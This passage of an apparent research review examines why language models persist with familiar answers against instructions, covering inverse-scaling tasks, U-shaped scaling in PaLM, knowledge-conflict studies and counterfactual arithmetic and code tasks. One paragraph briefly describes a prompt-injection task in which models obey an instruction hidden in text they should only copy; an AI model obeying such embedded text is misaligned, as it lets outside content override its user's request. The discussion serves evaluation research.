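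"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" concedes that "unexpected" is vague. A sequence of As and Bs could also end unexpectedly with a C, or by stopping early. People had no trouble choosing between A and B, but a score of zero may mean that the models never connected the word "unexpectedly" with the last symbol. Giving the models worked examples improved the trend with model size on this task, which fits that interpretation.

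### Strong priors and distractor tasks

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the errors on Memo Trap, Redefine and Resisting Correction to strong priors that conflict with the prompt. They explain the trend with size by saying that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, and therefore less on the prompt. They also include the prize's Prompt Injection task in this group, but it does not fit an explanation based on habit, because the model gets it wrong by obeying an instruction hidden in text that it should only copy or capitalize.

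"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" proposes a distractor task as the cause of inverse scaling on Pattern Match Suppression. A distractor task is an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one or that forms part of it. The paper illustrates the idea with NeQA, another prize-winning task, which adds "not" to ordinary questions. One item asks the model to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog" or "pigeon". The smallest models cannot handle the format, so they guess. Somewhat larger models know that a beagle is a dog but miss the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance. A still larger model might handle the negation too, and accuracy would recover.

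If a strong prior causes inverse scaling, a small model should do fairly well, because it has not yet learned the saying or the symbol's usual meaning well enough to be misled by it. If a distractor task is the cause, a small model should start near chance, because it can do neither the easy task nor the hard one. The smallest models were above chance on Redefine and usually right on Resisting Correction, which favours strong priors as the explanation for those tasks. Even the smallest models scored poorly on Pattern Match Suppression, which fits neither expectation well.

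The boundary between the two accounts is not firm, though. The organisers first gave Redefine as an example of a distractor task, in which the easier question is about the ordinary π, but later moved it to the strong-prior category. One could also describe Memo Trap as a distractor task, where reciting the proverb is the easy task and changing its ending is the hard one. The strong-prior account is closer to the idea of a habit because it attributes the error to how often the familiar answer appeared in training. Testing this would require varying the number of repetitions while keeping the instruction the same, which the contest did not do.

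Whether persistence is a failure depends on what one takes the model's goal to be. A commenter on *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize* asked whether GPT-3 has a goal, and noted that it will complete a prompt in which Otto von Bismarck comments on Pearl Harbor. The commenter argued that nobody counts this against GPT-3, because telling the truth was never its goal. Someone replied that GPT-3 should not be faulted for such answers, but that the people who chose the wrong objective, or used the model for the wrong purpose, are at fault. "Fonder" may be a good prediction by the standard of a base model's training, and wrong only by the standard of the user who asked for "heavy".

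### What the scoring can hide

Accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers an answer. The contest also calculated a loss, the average of −ln p over the items, where p is the rescaled probability of the correct answer. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.49 on each of two items, and another gives it 0.51 on the first and 0.01 on the second. The second model has a higher accuracy (50% against 0%) but a much worse loss (2.64 against 0.71).

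The possibility that the model would write a longer ending matters more for Memo Trap. A model could write "fonder" on the way to "Absence makes the heart grow fonder and the suitcase heavy", which would satisfy the instruction. Suppose it gives "fonder" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "heavy" 0.2. If the options are the bare words, "heavy" gets 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and the item counts as wrong. Now suppose each option includes a full stop, and the model would end the sentence there 20% of the time after "fonder" and 90% after "heavy". The probabilities become 0.10 and 0.18, so "heavy" gets 64% and the item counts as right. The full stop therefore removes most of this problem wherever the data include it.

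A more basic limitation is that the two options together may have only a small share of the probability. If the model gives "heavy." a probability of 0.02 and "fonder." 0.01, it passes the item, even though it would write the requested ending only about once in fifty attempts. This mostly affects small models, which have not learned the proverb well enough to give its usual ending a high probability.

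Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, let models complete the proverbs freely. At each step they took the most probable token, and they counted an answer as correct only if it matched the requested ending exactly. They then repeated the test with a method that strengthens the effect of the instruction. It computes the score of each token with and without the instruction, and adds the difference to the score with the instruction:

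s = z(with) + α[z(with) − z(without)]

This changes the log-odds of the familiar answer from h − g to h − (1 + α)g. Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for this test, which doubles the g term and leaves h unchanged.

| Model | Requested ending, ordinary writing | Requested ending, g doubled |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion weights | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| OPT, 30 billion | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 22.5% | 47.3% |
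| GPT-Neo, 20 billion | 37.1% | 57.3% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 23.8% | 57.1% |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 82.0% | 88.7% |

The six base models wrote the requested ending in only 23% to 37% of cases, so forced choice alone does not explain the contest's low scores. The FLAN-T5 models, which had instruction training, did far better. Accuracy did not consistently fall with size. From the smaller to the larger model in each base series, it fell by four points for OPT, rose by two for LLaMA and rose by almost fifteen for GPT-Neo. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but there is a reason to expect free writing and forced choice to give different ones. When a small model would write nonsense, it gets no marks in free writing but still gets about half marks in a forced choice, or more if it favours words that are in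 the prompt. Some of the small models' lead in the contest may have come from this, though it cannot account for the large models falling below chance.

The right-hand column shows that the instruction often had an effect even where the model failed. If the model chooses only between the two endings, doubling g changes an answer from familiar to instructed when h lies between g and 2g. The smaller LLaMA model's share of correct answers rose by 33 percentage points, so on roughly a third of the items the instruction apparently made the correct ending more likely, but not by enough to change the answer. Shi and colleagues also found that the improvement grew with size across the OPT series, and they suggest that larger models may rely more on prior knowledge. However, the method would also amplify a simple tendency to repeat the requested word, since the prompt without the instruction lacks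 that word too.

Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, used a scoring rule that allows longer endings. They counted an answer as correct if the last word of its first line was the requested one, so the line about the suitcase would pass. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. With ordinary sampling, the models gave the requested ending 66.0% of the time on average.

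Lee and colleagues also tried contrasting the prompt with different alternatives. Contrasting it with a prompt that had no instruction, much as Shi and colleagues did, raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Keeping the instruction but replacing its word with the one from another item raised it by 6.0 points. The second comparison changes only the target, so it comes closer to a baseline that would measure g fairly, but it still cannot separate following the request from repeating a word in the prompt. Not all of the remaining errors are persistence, because a quote that ends in a third word also counts as wrong. The models therefore gave the familiar ending in at most 34% of their answers.

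## Do larger models and more repetition make the familiar answer harder to override?

Overtraining a rat means letting it earn more rewards with the same response. The rough counterparts in a language model are how often the training text contained the familiar answer and how large the model is, since a larger model generally retains more of each text. Up to a point, larger base models and longer training make the familiar answer harder to override. However, the largest models partly recover on some tasks, and the evidence on repetition comes mostly from facts and ciphers, not sayings.

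### PaLM at four sizes

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of Google's PaLM on the prize tasks, using the contest's prompts and scoring. Training the largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly five times as many as for any model in the original contest.

| Task | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
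| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

On Memo Trap and Resisting Correction, accuracy falls as models get larger and then partly recovers, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On Redefine, accuracy falls with every increase in size. The largest model still scores 14 points below the smallest on Memo Trap, where it chooses the familiar ending for about three items in five, and 10 points below the smallest on Resisting Correction. The recovery on Memo Trap is probably real, because a 9-point rise on 936 items is too large to attribute to chance, but the 2.5-point dip before it could be due to chance.

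The smallest model is a poor baseline for these curves because it trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. The step from 1 to 8 billion weights therefore also brought almost twenty times as much text, and presumably many more copies of each proverb. Among the three models trained on equal amounts of text, scores on Resisting Correction improve at every step, scores on Memo Trap stay about level and then improve, and only scores on Redefine get worse. Much of the early drop may therefore come from the additional text rather than the larger size.

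Recovery is not guaranteed in other models either. GPT-4, as McKenzie and colleagues found, did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model.

Wei and colleagues explain the U-shape by proposing that medium-sized models do a distractor task instead of the real task, while large models can ignore the distractor. They call this explanation speculative and apply it to all eleven prize tasks, including those that McKenzie and colleagues later attributed to strong priors.

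If they are right, the smallest model should score near chance. The smallest PaLM model did so on Memo Trap but scored well above chance on Redefine and Resisting Correction. The idea is also hard to test. Wei and colleagues point out that measuring the distractor task alone would be an imperfect check, because the two tasks may help each other as well as compete. For example, a model that knows a proverb well may more easily identify which word it has been asked to change.

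### Why accuracy can fall while the instruction has more effect

The difference between h, the strength of the familiar answer without the instruction, and g, the effect of the instruction, can produce a U-shape without any distractor task. Here are three imaginary models of increasing size:

| Imaginary model | Familiar answer without the instruction | h | g | Instruction divides the odds by | Instructed answer |
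|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 95% | 2.94 | 2 | 7 | 28% |
| Medium | 99% | 4.60 | 3 | 20 | 17% |
| Large | 99.5% | 5.29 | 7 | 1,100 | 85% |

The instruction changes the medium model's odds almost three times as much as the small model's, yet the medium model follows it less often. This is because the odds of the familiar answer without the instruction are 99 to 1 in the medium model, up from 19 to 1 in the small one, which more than cancels the instruction's larger effect. From the medium to the large model, those odds only double, while the instruction's effect grows about 55-fold. Sensitivity to the instruction therefore rises with each increase in model size, but accuracy falls and then recovers.

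These percentages are probabilities for a single item, whereas PaLM's scores of 31.0% and 40.2% on Memo Trap are the percentages of items on which g exceeded h.

If repetition explained everything, the strength of "fonder" would depend only on how often it had followed the opening words and how much the network retained from each copy. The instruction would have the same effect in every model, so only h could change. It would rise with size and exposure, perhaps more and more slowly, so accuracy would fall or level off but never recover.

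PaLM's recovery on Memo Trap is evidence against this account. The models with 62 and 540 billion weights were trained on the same amount of text, and the larger one has presumably memorized proverbs at least as well, yet it gave the instructed ending more often. Most likely, g grew faster than h. Wei and colleagues did not run the prompts without the instruction, so h may have fallen instead, though that would be surprising in a larger model.

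The U-shape is still compatible with a habit that keeps getting stronger, as long as something else gets better at overriding it. In Miller and colleagues' model of habits, a goal-directed system works alongside the habit system and can override it. But the comparison with overtraining is weaker here, because extra training compute improves almost everything a language model does, including its use of instructions, while extra lever presses are not thought to make a rat better at planning.

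### Downward trends with no familiar answer

Accuracy can also fall as models get larger for reasons unrelated to memorized text. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights on 1,485 problems from standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), the small models outscored the large ones by an average of 28 points.

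Hakim traced the difference to wordiness. Seven of the models answered these problems again with a limit on length, such as 50 words for a mathematics problem. The four larger models gained 26 points and the three smaller ones lost 3, which narrowed the gap from 44 points to 15. The larger models moved ahead of the smaller ones on the school mathematics problems, but the limit did not help on the reading questions, which require combining several sentences.

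Hakim chose the 115 problems because the large models did poorly on them with the ordinary prompt, so the true effect may be smaller. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, and almost any change of prompt would have removed a few of them. Even so, the experiment gives good reason not to treat a downward trend as a sign of persistence when models write out their answers. Wordiness cannot explain PaLM's scores on Memo Trap, because Wei and colleagues only compared the probabilities of fixed answers and the model wrote nothing.

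### Probable answers and common tasks

If exposure matters, models should do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that have a fixed procedure and usually one right answer. In a shift cipher, for instance, the writer moves every letter a set number of places along the alphabet, and the reader moves it back. The procedure is the same whether the hidden message is likely or unlikely.

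GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. Its mistakes could be fluent sentences. For example, it decoded a message about something "not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

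McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) · P(output)

The second factor is how likely the output is as text, regardless of the task. Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network will not have estimated the first factor that precisely, so some wrong messages keep a small probability. Among those, the more likely texts have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's task can be expressed in this form, not that the model actually calculates the two factors.

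The same rule gives another way to read g. For a model whose probabilities are consistent with one another,

g = ln(P(instruction | instructed ending) / P(instruction | familiar ending))

where both endings follow the same opening words. If requests for a quote ending in "heavy" never came before a quote ending in "fonder", the bottom of the fraction would be zero and g would be infinite. However many copies of the proverb the model had seen, it would then obey. On this view, familiarity affects the answer only because the model has an imperfect grasp of what follows from a request, and its influence should fade as that grasp improves.

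Results from OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, partly supported this prediction. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and that it tended to write more reasoning when the answer was improbable. The frequency of the task itself mattered less than in earlier models. GPT-4 had been much better at the 13-place shift that internet forums use to hide spoilers than at a rare 2-place shift, whereas o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. A difference reappeared on harder tasks. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1-preview was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

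These experiments are only indirect evidence about persistence. Unlike "heavy", which competes with "fonder", the improbable messages had no well-known rival. The results therefore show that likely text is easier to produce, but not necessarily that it is harder to suppress. A model also gets less practice at a rare task, which would reduce g without increasing h.

### Over the course of training

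Researchers can study exposure more directly by testing saved copies of a model, called checkpoints, from different stages of its training. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) did this with Pythia, a series of open base models. They tested eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. Every size trained on the same collection of text, which avoids the problem with the smallest PaLM model.

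Accuracy on Memo Trap fell as models got larger and as they were trained more, and it fell faster during training in the larger models. The t-values for these three effects were about −10, −11 and −10, and values beyond 2 in either direction are usually taken as unlikely to be chance. These t-values overstate the certainty somewhat, because the 64 scores come from only eight models and so are not fully independent. This pattern of falling accuracy would be expected if each further copy of a proverb had a larger lasting effect on a larger network.

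The other tasks did not follow that pattern as closely. Redefine showed no overall trend with size or training, although accuracy appeared to fall during training in the two largest models. Accuracy on Resisting Correction improved with both, except that the 12-billion-weight model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training. Michaelov and Bergen note that, of the Anthropic models McKenzie and colleagues tested, only the one with 52 billion weights began to decline on that task. The decline may start at a different size for each task and series of models.

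Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, found a similar change during training when they tested facts instead of sayings. They gave Pythia models a text that contradicted a fact the models might have memorized, then asked about the fact. Early in training the models mostly gave the text's answer, and later they increasingly gave the memorized fact. The shift was strongest in the larger models. By the end of pretraining, the model with 6.9 billion weights gave the memorized fact 87% of the time and the text's answer 5%.

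A later checkpoint has been trained on more copies of proverbs and facts, but also on more of everything else, including examples of people doing as they are asked. Comparing checkpoints therefore cannot isolate the effect of repetition. To do that, one has to compare answers that appeared more and less often in the same model's training data.

### Do common facts resist more than rare ones?

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested whether models would repeat a false capital given in the prompt. For example, one prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with every wrong capital, which made 62,992 prompts. The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights gave the real capital.

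The model was also less likely to repeat the wrong capital when that city was a common one, which a simple repetition account does not easily explain. A common word should be easier to produce, which would lower h and make the wrong capital the stronger competitor. Perhaps the well-learned link between London and the United Kingdom makes it harder to attach London to Poland.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models from four families and added other kinds of facts, such as who wrote a book. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often (the rank correlation between size and this tendency was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers also measured what each model could recall with no contradiction in the prompt. The prize tasks lacked this baseline, and it changed the interpretation of some results. Small models hardly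 ever gave the memorized author of a book, but for several of them this was not evidence of flexibility, because they could not name any of the authors even without a contradiction.

Most companies do not publish their training data, so Fouilhé and colleagues used each country's frequency in general text to estimate how often it appeared in that data. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the real capital clearly more often for common countries than for rare ones. The effect was absent in others, including Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion weights. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may have learned even rare capitals thoroughly, or that general word frequency is a poor guide to its training text.

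A simpler explanation may be that these two Qwen3 models almost never gave the real capital with the standard wording (0.0% and 2.1% of the time), so frequency had almost nothing to influence. When Fouilhé and colleagues ended the prompt with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question, both models gave the real capital about 95% of the time. This change in wording had a larger effect than any the study found for frequency. Repetition inside the prompt also had a strong effect. Stating the false capital twice was enough to make Pythia models of every size choose it in at least 85% of cases.

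Differences in h show up in a model's answers only where h and g are fairly close. This may explain why a fact's popularity made little difference in four of five newer models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested the five instruction-tuned models on 450 facts, such as who directed a film, and measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. When a prompt contained only a false statement and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

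Jeripity Venkata then placed each model's own earlier answer in the conversation before the false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 now accepted the statement about 85% and 84% of the time, respectively, and in all five models facts about popular subjects were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 85% of false statements about the least popular group of subjects and 54% about the most popular. Exposure evidently still affected these models, but the effect was mostly hidden until something strengthened the familiar answer.

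*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models resisted contrary text most when a fact changes over time or is in dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. If only repetition mattered, such facts should be easier to override, because the training text splits its repetitions among several versions. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity was more useful for stable facts and that the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not improve the prediction.

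All of these studies use statements that contradict what the model has learned, and those statements can be false. A model that answers "Warsaw" after reading that the capital of Poland is London has given the true answer, and many users would prefer it. A model that writes "fonder" when the user has asked for "heavy" can't be justified in the same way, because a request cannot be false.

### Experiments that control the repetitions

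Kim and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, which let them decide what the training text contained. The text was invented biographies of 50,000 people, with facts such as each person's birthplace and university. Most documents described each person twice in different words. To test a network, the researchers changed the facts in a biography, put it in the prompt and asked about the person.

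When the training documents were consistent, repetition alone did not make the networks stick to their memorized answers. They learned the facts with high confidence but still followed the altered biography. During training, copying from earlier in a document had always given the right answer. Kim and colleagues then introduced errors into the first description of a person and left the later one correct. Altering 1% of the facts was enough to make the networks shift towards their memorized answers as training went on.

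In another version, some people appeared far more often than others. The second most common person appeared half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, so people in the most common 5% appeared about 160 times as often, on average, as those in the rarest 5%. With 1% errors in the text, the networks came to prefer the memorized facts about the common people but kept following the prompt for the rare ones, sometimes even when they could recall the right fact without the altered biography. Without the errors, they showed little preference for memorized facts, however confident they were.

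This is the closest thing to a controlled test of exposure, and it supports an effect of repetition, but only when the training text contains some evidence that prompts can be unreliable. In the rule for value-free habits, by contrast, a habit's strength depends only on how often the response has followed the cue.

Persistence can also grow because g shrinks. When everyone appeared equally often and 1% of the facts were wrong, the networks gradually lost the ability to use a biography of someone new, and their accuracy on new people fell to 31.5%. With the uneven frequencies, accuracy was 84.0%, apparently because the rare people kept giving the networks practice at reading the prompt. However, the networks were small, the texts were artificial, and the prompts contained altered facts rather than instructions.

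No one appears to have run the direct experiment on sayings, which would vary how many copies of a passage the training text contains and then tell the model to end the passage differently. Researchers have already built much of what it needs. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) describes models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights and passages from old books that appear between 1 and 128 times in the training text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar range with a 3-billion-weight model and 2,810 excerpts at each of twelve levels of repetition. Both study how well models memorize the passages, but neither tests whether an instruction can override what the model memorized.

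A pure repetition account predicts how much persistence should rise in such an experiment. In the simplified case with two possible words, the odds on the familiar ending eventually grow in proportion to the number of copies. If they were 10 to 1 after 8 copies, they would be about 160 to 1 after 128. An instruction with g = 3 divides the odds by 20, so the model would give the familiar ending about a third of the time after 8 copies and almost 90% of the time after 128. If persistence rose much less than that, either the extra copies added less to h than the simple case implies, or the instruction had more effect on the passages the model had memorized best. Running the same prompts without the instruction would distinguish between these explanations.

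## What happens when the rules of a familiar task are changed?

Language models learn familiar methods as well as familiar texts. They add in base 10 and count the positions in a Python list from zero because nearly everyone does. If a prompt changes one of these conventions, the usual method gives wrong answers, as it did when the prize's Redefine task gave π a new value. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* and found that the leading models of the time did much worse under the new rules. The best recent models have almost closed this gap on short problems, but it remains in smaller models and on longer problems.

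### Eleven tasks in two versions

Each task in the study has a default version and at least one counterfactual variant, which changes a rule in the prompt but needs roughly the same reasoning. A model that understands addition in general should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, but a model that has only learned base-10 sums should do worse in base 9.

Base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, the familiar answer. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 carries over. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, which gives another 0 and another carry, so the instructed answer is 100. (In ordinary notation, this sum is 25 + 56 = 81.) Wu and colleagues used only sums for which the base-10 answer is wrong.

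A model could also fail because it did not understand the new rule. To test for this, the researchers added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer depends on the same rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 18, which is followed by 20 in base 9.

They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM-2, with and without a request to think step by step. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores with that request.

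| Task | Changed rule | Default | Counterfactual | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's output | Positions start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Finding guitar chords | Lowest string tuned down to D | 42.5% | 25.8% | 100% |
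| Finding guitar chords | Two strings retuned to C and F | 42.5% | 10.0% | 100% |

The counterfactual programs use an invented language that matches Python except that it counts positions from 1 instead of 0. In the string "qrstu", position 4 holds "u" in Python and "t" in the invented language. The chess result is worse than it looks because half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. On the guitar task, GPT-4 kept more than half of its default score when the lowest string was tuned down to D, as many guitarists do, but less than a quarter with the rarer tuning.

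On the addition check, a model that ignored base 9 would still score about 50%, because half of the numbers ended in 0 and the number after 20, for example, is 21 in both base 9 and base 10. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, so both may have kept using base 10, and their scores of around 1% on the sums are weak evidence about their arithmetic. GPT-4's 90% is much better evidence that it understood the rule.

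As in Redefine, the model has to work out the new answer itself in these variants. They demand more than outcome devaluation, in which a rat only has to stop pressing a lever once its pellets have lost their value. A model working in a base other than 10 has to carry out a procedure it has seldom practised.

### Evidence against pure recitation

Memorized base-10 sums would not help a model add in base 9, yet the models scored above chance on most of the counterfactual variants. Wu and colleagues found that, on most tasks, the models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the changed ones. Within a task, the problems that were harder in the default version were usually harder in the variant too. For example, GPT-4 did better on some types of guitar chord than others in standard tuning, and it tended to do better on the same types in the altered tunings.

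This correlation would be surprising if the models only recited, because the number of base-10 sums a model had memorized would not predict how well it did in base 9. The more natural explanation is that both versions draw on a shared skill, such as lining up columns and carrying. But a model trained on more text has probably seen more of both bases, which could also explain the correlation, and the researchers warn that the correlations are not necessarily causal. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model to varying degrees.

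As the numbers being added grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's score fell from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 39% to 15% in base 9. In relative terms, the base-9 score fell by over 60% and the base-10 score by only 15%, as one would expect if memory were helping in base 10.

GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. The familiar base-10 answer to 27 + 62 is 89 whichever base the prompt names, so the model's tendency to give that answer should be about the same in bases 8 and 9. The 22-point difference between those two bases therefore probably comes from how well the model can use the instruction or do the arithmetic.

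One worked example in the prompt raised GPT-4's score on base-8 addition from 60% to 97%. One example can hardly teach a model to add, so GPT-4 must already have had most of the skill and failed to apply it. In base 9, one example raised the score only from 39% to 48%, and it took sixteen to reach 88%.

### Persistence or lack of skill?

A model that answers 89 when asked to add 27 and 62 in base 9 has probably kept to base 10, which is persistence. If it answers 90 or 110, it has more likely tried to use base 9 and made a mistake. An accuracy score counts all of these as wrong. Let q be the chance that the model keeps to base 10, and s the chance that it gets the sum right when it does use base 9:

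accuracy = (1 − q) × s

GPT-4's score of 38.6% could mean either that its base-9 arithmetic is perfect but it keeps to base 10 in 61.4% of cases, or that it always uses base 9 and gets 61.4% of the sums wrong. Its base-10 score can't be used to estimate s, its accuracy when it does use base 9, because it has had far more practice in base 10.

Counting how often the wrong answer is the one that would be correct under the usual rules would separate the two explanations, but some of those answers are ambiguous. The answer 89 is almost certainly not a slip in base-9 arithmetic, since base 9 has no digit 9. But 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 and 62 in base 9, so a model that answers 61 may have used base 10 or may have made an off-by-one error in base 9.

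Wu and colleagues score answers as right or wrong, but two of their tasks make it possible to roughly separate answers that follow the usual rules from other errors. In the drawing task, models wrote code to draw an object upside down or on its side. GPT-4 drew some objects, including a house and a penguin, the usual way up, although it had passed the check. Others, such as a cake and a unicorn, were crude or unrecognizable. Human judges considered orientation only for objects with a usual way up. For a quarter turn, GPT-4's score fell from 93% to 21% on those objects but only from 76% to 70% on the rest. Most of its trouble was therefore with turning objects rather than drawing them, although an unturned drawing could reflect either habit or difficulty with rotation.

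In the other task, models had to give the coordinates of three objects in a room after the compass directions were changed. With all the directions reversed, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 9 of 100 rooms, down from 98 under the usual directions. A model that never applied the change would have placed every object wrongly, but GPT-4 placed 36% of them correctly. Given that only 9 rooms were fully correct, it must have got one or two objects right in at least 41 others, so much of its failure came from applying the new directions inconsistently. PaLM-2 did better with the directions reversed (91%) than with the usual ones (84%), an exception to the usual correlation. Programs differ in whether the vertical axis points up or down, so PaLM-2 may have learned a different convention from GPT-4.

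In *MatheMagic*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) took sums from a set of school mathematics problems and changed the rules in nine ways, for example by making + mean multiplication or by reversing the digits of every number. Some prompts stated the rule, while others gave only examples from which the model had to infer it. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a reversion error if it was the one that standard arithmetic gives, and counted other wrong numbers separately as novel errors.

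With few examples, the 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 often reverted to standard arithmetic. As the number of examples grew, reversion errors became rarer on most tasks and novel errors became more common, because the model was now applying the new rule incorrectly. Even after 512 examples, reversion remained frequent for two of the harder rules, which swapped two digits or reversed their order.

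A smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 14 billion weights, answered 45% of all questions correctly when given 64 examples. On questions where standard arithmetic gives a wrong answer, it gave that answer 14.5% of the time. These figures suggest that persisting with standard arithmetic accounts for at most about a quarter of its mistakes, so treating every mistake as habit would overstate the effect roughly fourfold.

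A familiar meaning can also interfere without producing the familiar answer. O'Brien and colleagues compared swapped operators with arbitrary letters. A model had to infer from examples what "5 + 4" meant in one condition and what "5 A 4" meant in the other. With eight examples, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 96.4% with letters and 28.8% with swapped operators. With 512 examples, it scored 99.6% and 44.5%. The model could clearly learn a new meaning for a symbol, and nearly all of its difficulty with the swapped operators came from their old meanings. In the notation of the earlier sections, h is close to zero for the letter.

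Extra training on mathematics did not help either. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights improved when given more examples, but the version adapted for mathematics did not and tended to revert to standard arithmetic. This looks like the effect of overtraining, though the mathematical version may also have lost some of its general ability to learn from examples.

Models also sometimes avoid the familiar answer when it is correct. One rule rotated the digits of each number, which often changes nothing (rotating 52 by two places gives 52 again). The largest Qwen2.5 model did worse on this task when the prompt stated the rule than when the prompt gave only examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model told to expect unusual arithmetic may avoid the standard answer even when it is right. A model that always avoids the familiar answer would get full marks on a test with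 no questions where that answer is right.

### Swapped function names in Python

A test with only two options can avoid the problem of unexplained errors by making the familiar answer the only wrong one. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, did this with Python code. Python has a built-in function called "len", which measures the length of something, and another called "print", which displays it. A programmer can swap the two names with a single line:

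len, print = print, len

After a line of code that swaps the names len and print, a program that should display the length of x has to use len(print(x)), although almost every program in the training data uses print(len(x)). The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, put a swap line before each one, and compared the probabilities that models gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and to a version with the two names exchanged throughout.

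Every model preferred the original, now incorrect, code on every item, so accuracy was zero at all sizes and only the strength of the preference could vary. In OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT series, larger models preferred the original code more strongly. The correlation between size and loss (both on logarithmic scales) was 0.97 for GPT-3 and 0.94 for OPT, though each series had only a few sizes. The CodeGen models, which had much more training on code, showed little trend, and the FLAN-T5 models showed none.

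Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial word patterns and lack a deep understanding of code. But as with Memo Trap, larger models may respond more to the instruction and yet have learned the familiar answer even more strongly. Some may have memorized the original functions from GitHub.

Chat models did only slightly better when the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models between 10% and 18%. Scores this far below 50% indicate a consistent preference for the familiar version. Although the question was which program would work, the models may have partly judged style, since most programmers would consider swapping "len" and "print" a terrible idea.

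In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) repeated this test on later models. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, still scored 1.65% and 2.80%. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the items, about 100. Its true score could be a few points higher or lower, but the reversal is far too large to be due to chance.

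### The dispute over scrambled alphabets

Researchers have disagreed about whether a model's failures on analogies with changed rules are evidence about its ability to reason. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" The last letter moves one place along the alphabet, so the answer is i j k m. GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy, and the researchers argued that this ability had emerged from training without anyone intending it.

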